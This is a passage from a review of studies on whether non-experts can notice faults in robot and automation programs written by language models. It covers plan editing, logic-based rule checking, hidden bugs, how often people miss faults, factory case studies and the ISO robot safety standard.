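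Each participant did one task (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing the table) three times, each time with a different version of the interface and up to ten minutes for planning. The full version had everything described above. A second version showed only the main steps, and participants could not open them, step through them or edit the settings. A third showed no plan, so participants could only write prompts and watch the result.

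People revised their plans 6.9 times on average with the full version, 3.8 times when they saw only the main steps, and 3.7 times when they saw no plan. One possible reason is that editing a plan manually presumably avoided the wait for a generated one, which could be up to a minute and a half. People may also have noticed more things they wanted to change, or made smaller changes each time.

Despite the extra revisions, task scores did not differ significantly between the three versions. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 3 by counting completed parts of the task, such as placing the cup within 10 centimetres of the bowl. People felt more in control with the full version than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5) and rated the robot as easier to understand (4.77 against 4.34 out of 7). They also found the full version more demanding than the version that showed only the main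 steps.

Many participants valued being able to change a number instead of searching for the right words. But some who struggled to place objects kept writing new prompts even when they could edit the position directly. One person with the full version asked the system to move a bowl "to the left 3 inches". Schroder and colleagues suggest that people may not know which number corresponds to an idea like "next to".

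### Whether the corrections introduced new errors

Schroder and colleagues describe how one kind of new error arose, though they did not count new errors. A prompt similar to one that had worked sometimes produced a plan with the steps in a different order. This could leave an arm in a position from which it could not reach its next target. Six participants complained that similar prompts gave different plans. One was "still confused" about why a prompt that had worked failed when repeated.

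Testing a plan in parts does not avoid this problem. Twenty-one participants tried parts of the task separately and then combined them in a final prompt. For example, one person used three separate plans to have the robot put each cup and the bowl into a box, then asked for all three actions together, which generated a new, untested plan.

A plan can also contain a fault that is not apparent from the prompt or the score. In one table-setting plan that Schroder and colleagues publish, the arm releases the bowl and the cup about 2 centimetres above the height at which it picked them up, but releases the spoon 10 centimetres above its pickup height. The participant had asked only for the spoon to go five inches from the centre of the table, and it would land there unless it bounced. The extra height is visible in the block's settings, and perhaps in the simulation, but Schroder and colleagues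 do not report whether the participant noticed it.

The researchers logged every action and kept the earlier plans, so they could replay successive versions in the simulation and count how often a correction broke a part of the task that had worked before.

### Turning requirements into rules

In SkillComposer and SHRIMP, the user has to look for problems in each new version. In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work by having the user approve a list of rules, which software then applies to every plan.

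In one scenario, a counsellor must take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. Two of the three possible pairs can't be left alone together, so the counsellor has to bring one relative back to the waiting room. This is a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A plan may look reasonable but still leave the wrong pair alone at some point, which is easy to miss when reading it.

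GPT-4 extracts the requirements from the user's request and writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In this notation, G means "always", F means "at some point from now on", and U means "until". The requirements are then translated into a form that can be used by a model checker, a program that examines every state a plan goes through and reports which requirements the plan violates.

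GPT-4 also translates each rule back into ordinary language. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new translations of the others. The table gives three examples from Lee and colleagues' published templates.

| Requirement | Published formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| After baking the cheesecake, serve it at some point | `G (bakingCheesecake → F servingCheesecake)` | What the sentence says |
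| The robot cleans until it finishes or its battery dies | `G (robotCleaning U (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead))` | The robot cleans until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery need not clean at all |
| Everyone who starts in room L1 must reach room L2 | A formula that repeats person P1 where it should name the other three people | Only P1 has to arrive |

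The last two may be misprints in the paper, and Lee and colleagues do not report that participants received them. But a wrong rule could look just as plausible in the system, because the user approves a sentence written by a language model, and that sentence could match the original requirement even if the formula doesn't. GPT-4 also translates the plan for the model checker, so a mistake there would make the software check a different plan from the one on the screen.

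### How strict each rule should be

After approving the rules, the user sets a slider for each one. At 100%, a plan that breaks the rule is invalid. At lower settings, a plan can break the rule and still count as valid, with a notice to the user. The system checks each plan against only a sample of the rules, and rules with lower settings are less likely to be in the sample.

Four of the 12 participants said they didn't understand what the percentages did. One set the rule that nobody should travel without the counsellor to 70%, although the scenario described this as a hospital safety requirement. Six participants raised the percentages for rules that the language model kept breaking and lowered them for rules it was following, hoping to direct its attention to the difficult rules. But a revised plan can break a rule that the previous one followed, and lowering that rule's percentage makes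 the model checker less likely to catch this.

When the model checker finds a broken rule, the language model receives the result and revises the plan. It can produce up to three plans before the user has to change the rules or their settings.

### When the rules were wrong

Lee and colleagues' participants were 19 to 48 years old, and five had no familiarity with language models. Each participant worked on two of three scenarios (counselling, cooking for guests and planning a week) and used four versions of the system for each scenario.

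In the version without the step for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requirements and they couldn't correct it. One explained, "I can't verify that the constraints are 100% correct". Eight participants said that reviewing the rules helped them make sure the system had understood what they wanted.

However, the system started the translation over with each new request. Three participants wanted it to remember earlier rules, because changing one rule meant re-entering all the instructions. The model could then also mistranslate a rule that it had translated correctly before.

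The five people who gave up had all noticed that something was wrong. The study does not report how many participants ticked a wrong rule without noticing. Anyone who did would have received a plan that followed the wrong rule and a message that the plan was valid.

Participants rated the full system higher than a plain language model on output quality, usefulness and satisfaction. Lee and colleagues did not report how many of the final plans were correct, so the results show only that people thought the plans were better.

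### What the user still has to notice

The cup program from the beginning, which is missing the minus sign in the tray position on lines 8 and 9, shows how the ways of correcting a program differ.

| Way of correcting | What the user must notice | How a fault could remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in other words | The cup lands beside the tray, and anything else that changes in the new program | The model fixes the position but also changes another step |
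| Change the step directly | Which number is wrong, and that it occurs twice | The user corrects line 8 but not line 9, so the cup still lands beside the tray |
| Let the system repair itself | Any fault in the program that the system accepts | The evaluator overlooks the missing sign, or cannot tell from the code that the arm moves too fast |

None of the three main studies measured how many errors remained after the corrections. Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, came closer to measuring this for people who rephrased their requests. Their system used a video to plan how to wipe a tray, but the plan covered only part of the tray. Ten people, four of them with no robot programming experience, revised the plan by speaking to GPT-4o.

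The ten participants made 24 requests and were fully satisfied with 17 of the results. Four were only partly satisfactory, because the model had left out part of the request or made changes nobody had asked for. The other three were unsatisfactory, so the participants restored the previous plan and tried again. All ten ended up with a plan that cleaned the tray. The experimenter also rated each result and mostly agreed with the participants, which suggests that the participants noticed most of the obvious problems in this short plan.

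Rewording a request can also cause errors. In a separate test of the same system, the request "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?" called for more water, but the model tilted the jug less, perhaps because of the word "less".

### Errors that build up over longer conversations

Longer conversations give a model more chances to break something that worked. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured this in ordinary programming, without participants or robots. Six models each wrote 542 short Python functions, then carried out seven further requests on each function, such as adding input checks. The researchers ran the same tests after every round. By the end, 40% to 73% of the functions, depending on the model, passed fewer tests than their first versions had.

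In a sample of 384 failures, 56% came from new code that conflicted with earlier code, and only 21% from forgotten requirements. Reminding the model of earlier requirements therefore helped less than testing its work. With DeepSeek-V3, reminders reduced the share of functions that got worse from 43% to 37%. Running the tests after each round, and retrying once from the last working version if the results had worsened, reduced the share to 12.5%.

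The models are older, and the requests added features instead of correcting faults, so we can't infer from these rates how often a robot program would get worse. The testing method could still be useful. Once a user has confirmed that the cup lands on the tray, a system could save that result as a check and run it in simulation after every later correction. The user would then only have to notice faults that the saved checks don't cover.

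The information the model receives also matters. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models solved more of 32 difficult programming problems when they received error messages and details of failed tests. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement were unlikely to succeed if the first three or four attempts had failed, and that some programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. A user who types "It still doesn't work" gives the model very little information, which may be one reason some of the life scientists who used Alchemist took so long to debug by prompting.

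A successful correction may also stop working when the surroundings change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports this problem for typed corrections to behaviour a robot had learned, though not for generated programs. The corrected cup program would have the same problem because its tray position is a fixed number. If someone moved the tray, the robot would again put the cup down in the wrong place.

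## Which errors people miss and which knowledge helps them notice

Most of the evidence so far is about faults that participants or the system found and tried to correct. The table shows what each study counted and whether its published results could reveal missed faults.

| System and researchers | Participants | What participants could check | What the researchers counted | Could the results reveal a miss? |
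|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemist, Karli and colleagues | 10 | Explanation, preview, optional code, moving arm | Errors, times, SUS | No, because they don't show which errors each person noticed |
| Cocobo, Ge and colleagues | 16 | Explanation, flowchart, robot | Completion as judged by participants, SUS | No, because nobody else judged the programs |
| GenComUI, Ge and colleagues | 20 | Conversation, route map, robot | Completion, time, turns | No, for the same reason |
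| Robo-Blocks, Sato and colleagues | 14 | Hints, blocks, simulator, robot | Use of hints, SUS | No, because nobody compared the programs with the participants' goals |
| PRAISE, Gargioni and colleagues | 9 | Chat summary, form | Completion, difficulties, user experience | No, because they don't list the errors in the forms |
| RoboCritics, Kim and colleagues | 18 | Code, simulation and, for half the group, critics | Program quality, SUS, workload | In part: the scores reveal faults, but not who noticed them |
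| SkillComposer, Woods and Seifi | 12 | Function list, explanation, live simulation | Success, prompts, time, SUS | In part: some tasks failed, but participants may have known |
| SHRIMP, Schroder and colleagues | 35 | Plan, simulation | Task score, revisions, ratings | In part, for the same reason |
| VeriPlan, Lee and colleagues (no robot) | 12 | Rules, plan, model checker's results | Ratings, use of the system | No, because they don't show how many plans were correct |
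| Spoken replanning, Merlo and colleagues | 10 | Revised plan | Satisfaction, experimenter's rating | In part: the two ratings can be compared, but not fault by fault |

None of these ten studies, which had 156 participants in total, reports a miss rate. In RoboCritics, SkillComposer and SHRIMP, the researchers knew that some programs or tasks had gone wrong, but a miss rate also requires knowing whether participants noticed. They could have learned much of this by asking after each task, "Is anything still wrong with this?"

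Seeding programs with known faults would give a cleaner measure of which errors people miss. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that did this with generated robot programs, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest match was *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022). Its participants guided a robot arm by hand and thought they were programming it, but the researchers had programmed all its actions in advance. A computer logged participants' facial movements as the arm worked and made errors. Such reactions might show that someone has noticed a visible fault, but they are less useful for counting misses, since a person can notice a fault without showing it.

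### How different faults come to light

For someone checking a program, a fault's effect often matters more than its cause. Some faults stop the program. Others produce a wrong result, make the arm move unsafely, or have no visible effect until the robot encounters an untested situation.

People are unlikely to miss an error that stops a program, but models can get better at avoiding such errors faster than they get better at the task. In *ROBO-INSTRUCT*, Hu, Guha and colleagues (2024) trained small models on robot programs that had passed checks in a simulator. Before training, about 61% of the programs from a small version of CodeLlama failed on the RoboEval tasks, and 38% produced an error the simulator could detect. After training, 34% failed and 17% produced such an error.

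If the figures describe the same programs, failures without an error fell only from about 22% of programs to 17%. Their share of all failures rose from 37% to 50%. These models are small and out of date, but the pattern makes sense because the training examples had passed a simulator that could detect only certain faults. Users of a better model may therefore have fewer faults to find, but a larger share of those faults may be difficult.

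A person has to look in the right place and know what should be there to notice a wrong result. Almost anyone would notice a cup wrongly placed beside a tray. A pharmacist who has confused two similarly named mixing actions would find the error harder to notice, because the robot may mix the powder smoothly either way.

Unsafe movement can be difficult to judge even when it is visible. Both RoboCritics groups could replay the simulation, but the scores don't show which motion faults people noticed. P8, who had critics, said, "I think the biggest thing I focused on was collisions", and explained that the critic's description had drawn attention to them. Warnings can help people decide where to look. They might also distract people from faults that have no warning, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

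### A robot that keeps hold of a toy

Faults that depend on the situation can survive both careful reading and a successful test. Hu and colleagues describe one in a program that collects toys from several rooms and takes them to the living room. The version below is a reconstruction from their description:

```
1  for room in other_rooms:
2      go_to(room)
3      if is_in_room("toy"):
4          pick("toy")
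5          go_to("living room")
6          if not is_in_room("toy"):
7              place("toy")
```

The fault is in line 6, which makes the robot put its toy down only if the living room doesn't already contain one. It delivers the first toy correctly. When it returns with the second, it finds the first toy there and keeps the second in its gripper. It then goes to a third room and tries to pick up another toy, which fails because it can hold only one object.

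What a user sees depends on how many rooms contain a toy, assuming that the living room has none at the start:

| Rooms with a toy | What happens | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| One | The robot delivers the toy | Nothing wrong |
| Two | The robot delivers the first toy and finishes with the second in its gripper | A missing toy, but no error message |
| Three | The robot fails when it tries to pick up the third toy | An error in the third room |

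Each line of the code looks reasonable by itself, so reading it doesn't help much unless the person follows it through several rounds of the loop, keeping track of what is in the living room and what is in the gripper.

Hu and colleagues considered three of their other faulty examples easy for people to recognise and presented this one as harder to find by inspection. They are probably right, but they did not test this with people. Some programmers would spot the odd condition in line 6 immediately.

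Their simulator finds such faults by generating the robot's surroundings as the program runs. When a program first checks whether a room contains a toy, the simulator picks an answer at random and stores it. It then tests whether later actions are possible, for example whether the gripper is empty before the robot picks something up. The researchers ran each program 100 times to cover different situations.

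Repetition matters because the error appears in only some runs. Suppose the living room is empty, the robot visits three other rooms, and each has an even chance of containing a toy. On average, only one run in eight will have toys in all three rooms and produce the error. The chance of never seeing the error in ten runs is (7/8)<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%; over 100 runs, it is less than two in a million. A person watching ten runs might still notice a toy left in the gripper, but few people would watch that many.

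The error message can also draw people's attention to the wrong place. In the toy program, the robot fails in the third room because of a decision it made earlier in the living room. *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs on Service Mobile Robots* (2019) describes the same general problem, in which a robot may carry out several more steps before it can detect that an earlier action failed. The paper argues that non-experts find this difficult because they have no training in how robots fail. This claim is part of the paper's case for its new programming language and isn't based on a measurement of what non-experts notice.

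Random testing still can't catch a program that omits something the user requested, such as checking whether an apple is there. To fix such mismatches, Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the request to fit the program. This works for training data, which only needs each request to match its program, but an end user would want the system to change the program instead.

### Business users look for flaws in data analyses

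More direct evidence about missed faults comes from outside robotics. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, people who worked in marketing, sales or business development examined data analyses generated by a language model. None had professional experience in programming or data science, but all used marketing data at work at least monthly.

The first survey had ten participants and eight tasks, based on 27 weeks of data from a fictional TV company. The model wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary, so misleading explanations should not be the reason participants missed errors.

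Participants had good reasons to look carefully. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. The flaws were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The researchers listed them and recorded who noticed each one.

In one task, the model had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants missed this flaw (50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%). Participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

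Participants were better at noticing faulty logic than missing steps. When the model had to add factors that might help predict sales, nobody named the ones it should have included. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sales peaks left out seasonal effects. Noticing this did not require knowledge of statistics. People who work in marketing would be expected to know that sales vary with the season, but most participants did not apply that knowledge to the model's explanation.

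The paper also reports that 72.2% of the flaws people identified involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing knowledge, and 40.7% required neither. A flaw could belong to more than one type. These percentages cover only the flaws people found, so they don't show what proportion of each type people missed. They also don't all match the stated total of 79 flaws. All three would match a total of 54, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

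A second survey, with 18 people, tested whether a clearer layout helped. Everyone saw the explanation divided into steps, and for half of the tasks they also saw two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. This difference could be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about .13). On four other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw the alternatives. The researchers suggest that alternatives may encourage critical thinking, though technical ones can overwhelm people.

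Some participants judged the alternatives much better than others, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference. Participants also raised mistaken objections. For example, one manager thought the model should use more of the data for testing than for training, which is not normally good practice. Studies of checking should therefore count false alarms as well as missed errors.

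Alchemist's users were in a similar position when they relied on GPT-4's explanation instead of the code. But they could also watch the arm and see faults such as a cylinder being knocked over, while business users had no such visible sign that a statistical method was unsuitable. People may therefore notice visible robot faults more often than the business users noticed flaws. The results are more worrying for missing steps, such as a visitor program with no instructions for unknown visitors, because the fault may not be visible until an unknown visitor arrives.

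### Home automation rules that nobody asked the users to check

Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, in *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, studied 14 people with intellectual disabilities, who watched eight videos of a smart home and gave instructions for making the same things happen. The researchers classified 56 of the 127 instructions as rules and gave these to ChatGPT-4o, with a list of devices and a basic floor plan.

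Two researchers judged the resulting pseudo-code, a simplified form of program. Nineteen of the 56 outputs (33.93%) contained practical errors. Six had direct implications for safety. The procedure did not include showing participants the outputs or asking them to check anything, so the 33.93% does not measure how well people with intellectual disabilities can find errors.

The outputs show why someone would need to check more than whether the program followed the request. One participant's rule was "you have to warn if the house is on fire". The generated code sent a warning, but it also unlocked the door, opened the window and turned on the ceiling lamp in any room where it detected fire. Andrao and colleagues considered this dangerous because it could help fire and smoke spread.

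Another participant described lighting a fireplace on a cold night, and the model produced an evacuation procedure. The participant would probably have noticed that mistake in a plain-language summary. The open window is a less obvious mistake, since someone might approve it as a way to let smoke out, and nobody would start a real fire to test the program. A person trained in fire safety could object to the window without knowing how to program, provided the summary mentioned it.

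### Programming, robotics and domain knowledge

The smart-home example calls for domain knowledge, which means understanding what the job requires. Programming knowledge helps people follow loops, conditions and stored values. Robotics knowledge covers the robot's body and senses, such as how an arm bends, how fast it moves and what a gripper can hold. The table lists which kind of knowledge would be most useful for the faults described so far, based on inference rather than measured effects.

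| Fault | Most useful knowledge | What the person would have to realise |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps hold of a toy | Programming | The condition gives a different answer on the second round |
| The arm's path creates a pinch point | Robotics | A different route could keep the links apart |
| The robot mixes a powder for 10 seconds instead of 100 | Domain | The recipe needs more time |
| The system opens a window in a burning room | Domain | Fresh air can help the fire spread |

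The Alchemist study can't separate the effects of knowing code from those of knowing robots, because its roboticists knew both. Stronger evidence about domain workers comes from factories that use injection moulding, in which a machine forms plastic parts in a mould and a robot removes them. In *Assessing industrial end-user programming of robotic production cells* (Mayr-Dorn, Winterer and colleagues, 2023), industry specialists inspected and changed realistic programs for a robot, a moulding machine and other equipment, though no language model had written these programs.

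The specialists used both a familiar chart-based language and Blockly, a block language that was new to them. They understood the programs about equally quickly in both. But they had several kinds of difficulty with both because the robot's physical actions were closely connected with software signals between the machines, so simpler notation would not have solved the problem. Mayr-Dorn and colleagues recommend that software also suggest which commands to use and in what order.

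These results concern how people understand and change programs, not which errors they miss. Someone may understand a program quickly and still overlook an error in it. Even so, the results make it less likely that a flowchart or a set of blocks is enough for people who know the work but not the program to notice errors.

*Considerations for using Block-Based Languages for Industrial Robot Programming* (Mayr-Dorn, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier pilot that shows such difficulties in more detail. A handful of people had to change a program that factories use by adding a station that engraved an identifier on each plastic part with a laser. The program had 170 elements, with 32 conditional branches and 18 places where actions ran in parallel. The participants were one of the researchers, an employee of a research centre and some students. None of them were moulding specialists,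 and the researchers treated their observations as anecdotal.

In both languages, people found it hard to see which commands ran at exactly the same time. They also had to open many collapsed sections to find where a change belonged. With the chart language, they sometimes mistook one branch of a condition for the other because of where the editor placed the label. Blockly avoids that problem, but it can't show users which actions the two machines need to coordinate.

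Participants using the chart language also struggled to tell which of two similarly named signals the program would use. The moulding machine and the disposal station each had a signal indicating that the next part should be discarded. The block version took its signals from the same machines, so it probably had the same ambiguity. To choose correctly, a person needs to know how this particular installation works, which someone with general programming or robotics training may not know.

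Domain workers might help most by suggesting situations to test. The factory program had to treat its first cycle differently because no finished part was ready to collect. It also had to handle a restart after an interrupted run, when the robot might still be holding a part. This case closely resembles the fault in the toy program. An operator who has restarted a machine with a part in the gripper may think to test it, even if they can't find the fault in the code.

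Domain knowledge alone is probably not enough for people to notice errors. The business users knew about sales, but most still missed the absence of seasonal effects. A robot's actions may be easier to relate to familiar work than a statistical method is, but two PRAISE participants initially couldn't connect the screen with work in the laboratory. Domain workers may need to see the job in familiar terms before their knowledge helps them. No study in the table tested whether showing it that way reduces the share of errors they miss.

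### Measuring how many faults get through

For programs with at most one fault each, the number that reaches the robot follows from a simple product:

```
share of programs that reach the robot with a fault
    = share of generated programs with a fault × miss rate
```

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.5 wrote a correct program about 88% of the time, so about 12% were faulty. If users fixed every fault they noticed without adding another, but missed 15% of the faults, 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.018 of all programs would reach the robot with a fault, or 18 in every 1,000. If they missed half, 60 in every 1,000 would. These numbers only illustrate the calculation, since newer models and different tasks will have different failure rates.

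When a better model produces fewer faults, the number that people miss may not fall in proportion. Suppose 20 of 100 programs each contain one fault. People notice all 15 obvious faults but miss half of the five subtle ones, so they miss 2.5 faults on average, a miss rate of 12.5%. If a new model removes all the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, people still miss 2.5 faults on average, but the miss rate rises to 50% because only five faults remain. Researchers therefore need to measure the miss rate again when the model changes.

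A small study can't show that the miss rate is low, even if nobody misses anything. Suppose 18 people, the number in the RoboCritics study, each check one program with a seeded fault and all 18 notice it. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)<sup>18</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − m)^18 = 0.05
m = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153
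```

The true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 15%. With one miss among the 18 checks, the upper bound would be about 24%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 checks without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

Ideally, those 299 checks would come from 299 people. If 18 people each checked 17 programs, there would be 306 checks, but one unusually careless or careful person could skew the results. Someone who found a fault once would also know what to look for next time. A study can use repeated checks if its analysis allows for both effects.

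The faults need to vary too. Even if 299 people all noticed a cup beside a tray, we wouldn't know whether they would notice excess speed. Researchers could seed faults that models have produced, such as those in the programs that Hu and colleagues' simulator rejected. They would still have to add wrong results and unsafe movements that the simulator can't detect.

Some programs should contain no fault, because a participant who rejects every program would otherwise get a perfect score. Participants should also say what is wrong and where, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as noticing. At least one group should not be told that faults are present, because people who are told to look for faults may miss fewer than they would in ordinary use. The business users knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas one RoboCritics participant, who was trying to finish a task, accepted automatic fixes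 without reading them.

Researchers could compare these kinds of knowledge by giving the same programs to domain workers, roboticists and programmers who don't work with robots. If pharmacists noticed wrong mixing times but missed pinch points, and roboticists did the reverse, that would be evidence for having both check programs. An average score for each group could hide this difference, so the study would need to report each group's miss rate for each type of fault.

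## How far laboratory tasks stand in for workplaces

Even a careful measurement of missed faults would describe only the people and conditions in one experiment. At work, a technician or pharmacist might use the same robot for months, with colleagues nearby and materials that cost money. Three other studies come closer to industrial work, but none measured how well people checked a generated program.

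### Twenty-nine people on a simulated assembly line

In *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM-Supported Industrial Workflows*, Trapero, Robin and colleagues had 29 people put coloured batteries into the slots of a housing while a robot arm worked beside them. The participants were 27 years old on average, and the preprint does not give their occupations. They went round four stations ten times, with 15 seconds at each. Everyone did this twice, once with a fixed robot script and once with a script that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

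The fixed script covered only two of the four stations, where participants copied a colour pattern from a screen and the robot took the finished piece away. The other two stations represented an unexpected change in production. The robot stood idle there, and participants had to work out the right batteries by mental arithmetic.

In the other condition, participants typed a request before the work began, for example to include all four stations. The model wrote a script that included them, and the task at every station was then to copy a pattern, with no arithmetic.

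| Measure | Fixed script | Generated script |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces with errors | 27.85% | 1.03% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 73 | 29 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 73 | 35 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 61 | 21 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 93 | 90 |

Trapero and colleagues conclude that the language model reduced strain and made the process more reliable. But the errors were batteries in the wrong slots, not faults in a script, and the two conditions involved different work. If participants copied patterns equally well in both, the error rate *a* on the arithmetic pieces follows from the averages:

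```
27.85 = (1.03 + a) / 2
a ≈ 54.7
```

With 15 seconds per piece, people could plausibly get about 55% of the arithmetic wrong, so the harder task could explain the whole difference. An engineer's script for all four stations would presumably have helped just as much. The experiment does show that people could get a working script quickly, with 1.2 prompts on average.

Before the robot moved, ordinary software checked the script's syntax and displayed the planned sequence as text. Trapero and colleagues describe this preview as a safeguard, but they don't report whether anyone read it or rejected a script because of it. The 29 people averaged 1.2 prompts each, so they made about five to seven requests in total beyond each person's first. Some of these may have come from people who noticed a problem in the preview, but Trapero and colleagues don't explain them.

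The preview was also hard to use because it listed coordinates, which participants had to match mentally to the stations. The researchers recommend replacing it with a three-dimensional view. However, participants had less to check than in Alchemist, because the model could only arrange ready-made movements between fixed positions.

### Three people and a simulated packing station

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed RoboCritics) tested a different way to request a program. The user demonstrates a task while explaining it aloud, and a model that processes images and text writes the program. The user checks the program by looking at a diagram of its decisions and watching it run with spoken commentary.

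In the main study, 20 soccer players taught the system tactics. For the factory test, the researchers recruited three more people without requiring any particular experience. They used a desktop computer simulation of a mobile robot, a worker and some boxes. Each person either taught the robot to bring boxes to the worker or taught the worker when to signal for a box and pack it.

Participants judged the results themselves. For the robot's task, they gave 0 to 2 points each for whether the robot fetched the box, took it to the right place and put it down, and whether the worker could then pack it. A robot that rushed up to the worker could still get full marks, because participants did not score its speed or its distance from the worker.

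The researchers call the test an "existence proof" because it was meant to show that their method can work outside soccer, and three people are enough for that. According to the paper, all three ended up with programs that accurately represented what they wanted, but the description of the test gives no scores. The test can't show how often factory workers would succeed or what they would overlook.

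The soccer study is more informative about checking. Seven of the 20 participants' programs did not improve on either of the study's two measures after feedback. Four of these programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system did not indicate which condition. A packing robot with this fault might wait forever for a raised hand. The worker would notice that the robot had stopped, but would probably need help to find out why.

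### Changes to a company's robot programs

Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, studied real industrial programs but did not run a user study. AKE Technologies, a company that builds production systems, gave them 466 backups from 75 projects with ABB robot arms. AKE's developers often reuse a movement routine from an old project and adapt it to a new one.

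The researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to make three kinds of change to 1,720 simple routines, with ten attempts at each. The table gives the results for requests in English. Its middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Change | All ten attempts correct | Some correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one setting, such as the speed | 74.1% | 25.2% | 0.6% |
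| Add an intermediate position | 39.9% | 52.1% | 8.0% |
| Reverse the route | 52.9% | 30.9% | 16.3% |

Fares and Herbold count a routine as solved if at least one attempt was correct, which gives an accuracy of 92% for adding a position. A person who asked only once would have a lower chance of a correct answer, somewhere between 45% and 87%, because routines solved on only some attempts had between one and nine correct out of ten.

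Automatic rules could identify the correct attempts because the company has strict coding standards and the routines were of the simplest kind. The rules also checked that the model had changed only what it was supposed to. In the few routines where the model never changed a setting correctly, it had often altered another setting as well, usually the speed. A person who had asked for a different tool might check only the tool and miss the new speed.

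Fares and Herbold conclude that full automation may be possible for the simplest changes, but that developers have to check the rest. The company's developers doubted that automating simple changes would save them much time.

### How workplace conditions could affect checking

The table compares the studies with ordinary work. The last column is inference, because none of the studies compared checking in a laboratory with checking at work.

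| Condition | Example from a study | Likely difference at work | Probable effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Alchemist's life scientists were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers aged 25 to 29 | People with many years in the job | They notice more wrong settings for the task |
| Length of use | RoboCritics participants had ten minutes per task | Months of use | They know the common faults better but may look less carefully |
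| Positions of objects | The RoboCritics developers entered every position by hand | People move and replace things | An earlier check becomes unreliable |
| Time pressure | Trapero and colleagues timed the assembly, but not the request | Production waits for the new program | They check less |
| Cost of an error | Alchemist's task used beads and plastic vessels | Spoiled medicine, broken equipment or injury | They read more carefully but do fewer test runs |
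| Other people nearby | The worker in the packing test was simulated | Colleagues who have never seen the program | They have more situations to consider |
| Later maintenance | Participants did not have to maintain their programs | Colleagues reuse and adapt them | Later users may assume that someone has already checked |

Work experience should help people most with faults in the task itself, but it may not always help, since the business users overlooked seasonal sales.

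Longer use could make people better or worse at catching errors. SkillComposer's participants learned within one session that the simpler system needed small instructions, so regular users would probably learn which requests tend to go wrong. But trust can also develop quickly, as it did for one PRAISE participant, and after months of mostly correct programs, people may have even less reason to check them closely.

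When objects move, a program can become wrong without anyone changing it. A person who checks the cup program on Monday has no reason to check it again on Tuesday, but a colleague may have moved the tray. A camera could compare the positions of objects with those in the program before every run, which would be more reliable than expecting people to remember to check.

The effect of time pressure on checking is hard to judge from these experiments because they rarely applied it to checking alone. Trapero and colleagues describe the cost of keeping a production line waiting for a programmer. An operator who types a request instead would be under the same pressure to restart the line. They might put off dealing with movement warnings, as P14 did in RoboCritics, and never return to them.

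Mistakes waste almost nothing with Alchemist's beads or PRAISE's simulated robot, but a pharmacist who tests a program with the real ingredients may have to throw them away. The risk of such losses could make people more careful, but it also makes testing with real materials, the most informative check, more expensive.

Other people may act in ways that the person who wrote the request did not anticipate. In the packing test, the simulated worker did only what the participant had specified. A real colleague might reach for the box before the robot has put it down. That colleague may be in more danger than the person who approved the program, because the approver knows where the arm will go next.

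Programs also stay in use after the session in which someone made them. AKE's backups show how common reuse can be, and reuse could spread a fault in one routine to several production lines. The person who adapts an old program may look only at the new parts, especially if the old ones have worked for years. Larger programs are also harder to check. Five of the 20 soccer players found the decision diagrams harder to interpret as they grew, even though those programs described a single tactic.

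### What safety rules require when a program changes

ISO 10218-2, from the International Organization for Standardization, is an important standard for industrial robot installations. Its current edition (ISO, 2025) defines a "robot application" as the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the supporting equipment and the task program. A new program therefore changes the application, even if the hardware stays the same.

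The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm designed for work near people may still be unsafe with some programs. The danger also depends on what the arm carries. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues, and changing a single name in a generated program could switch the arm from one to the other.

Validation under the standard includes guards, protective devices, safety function settings and the limits for contact with a person's body. An end user who reads a flowchart or watches a simulation checks none of these. Approval in a chat window could therefore confirm that the robot will do the right task, but it would not replace this validation.

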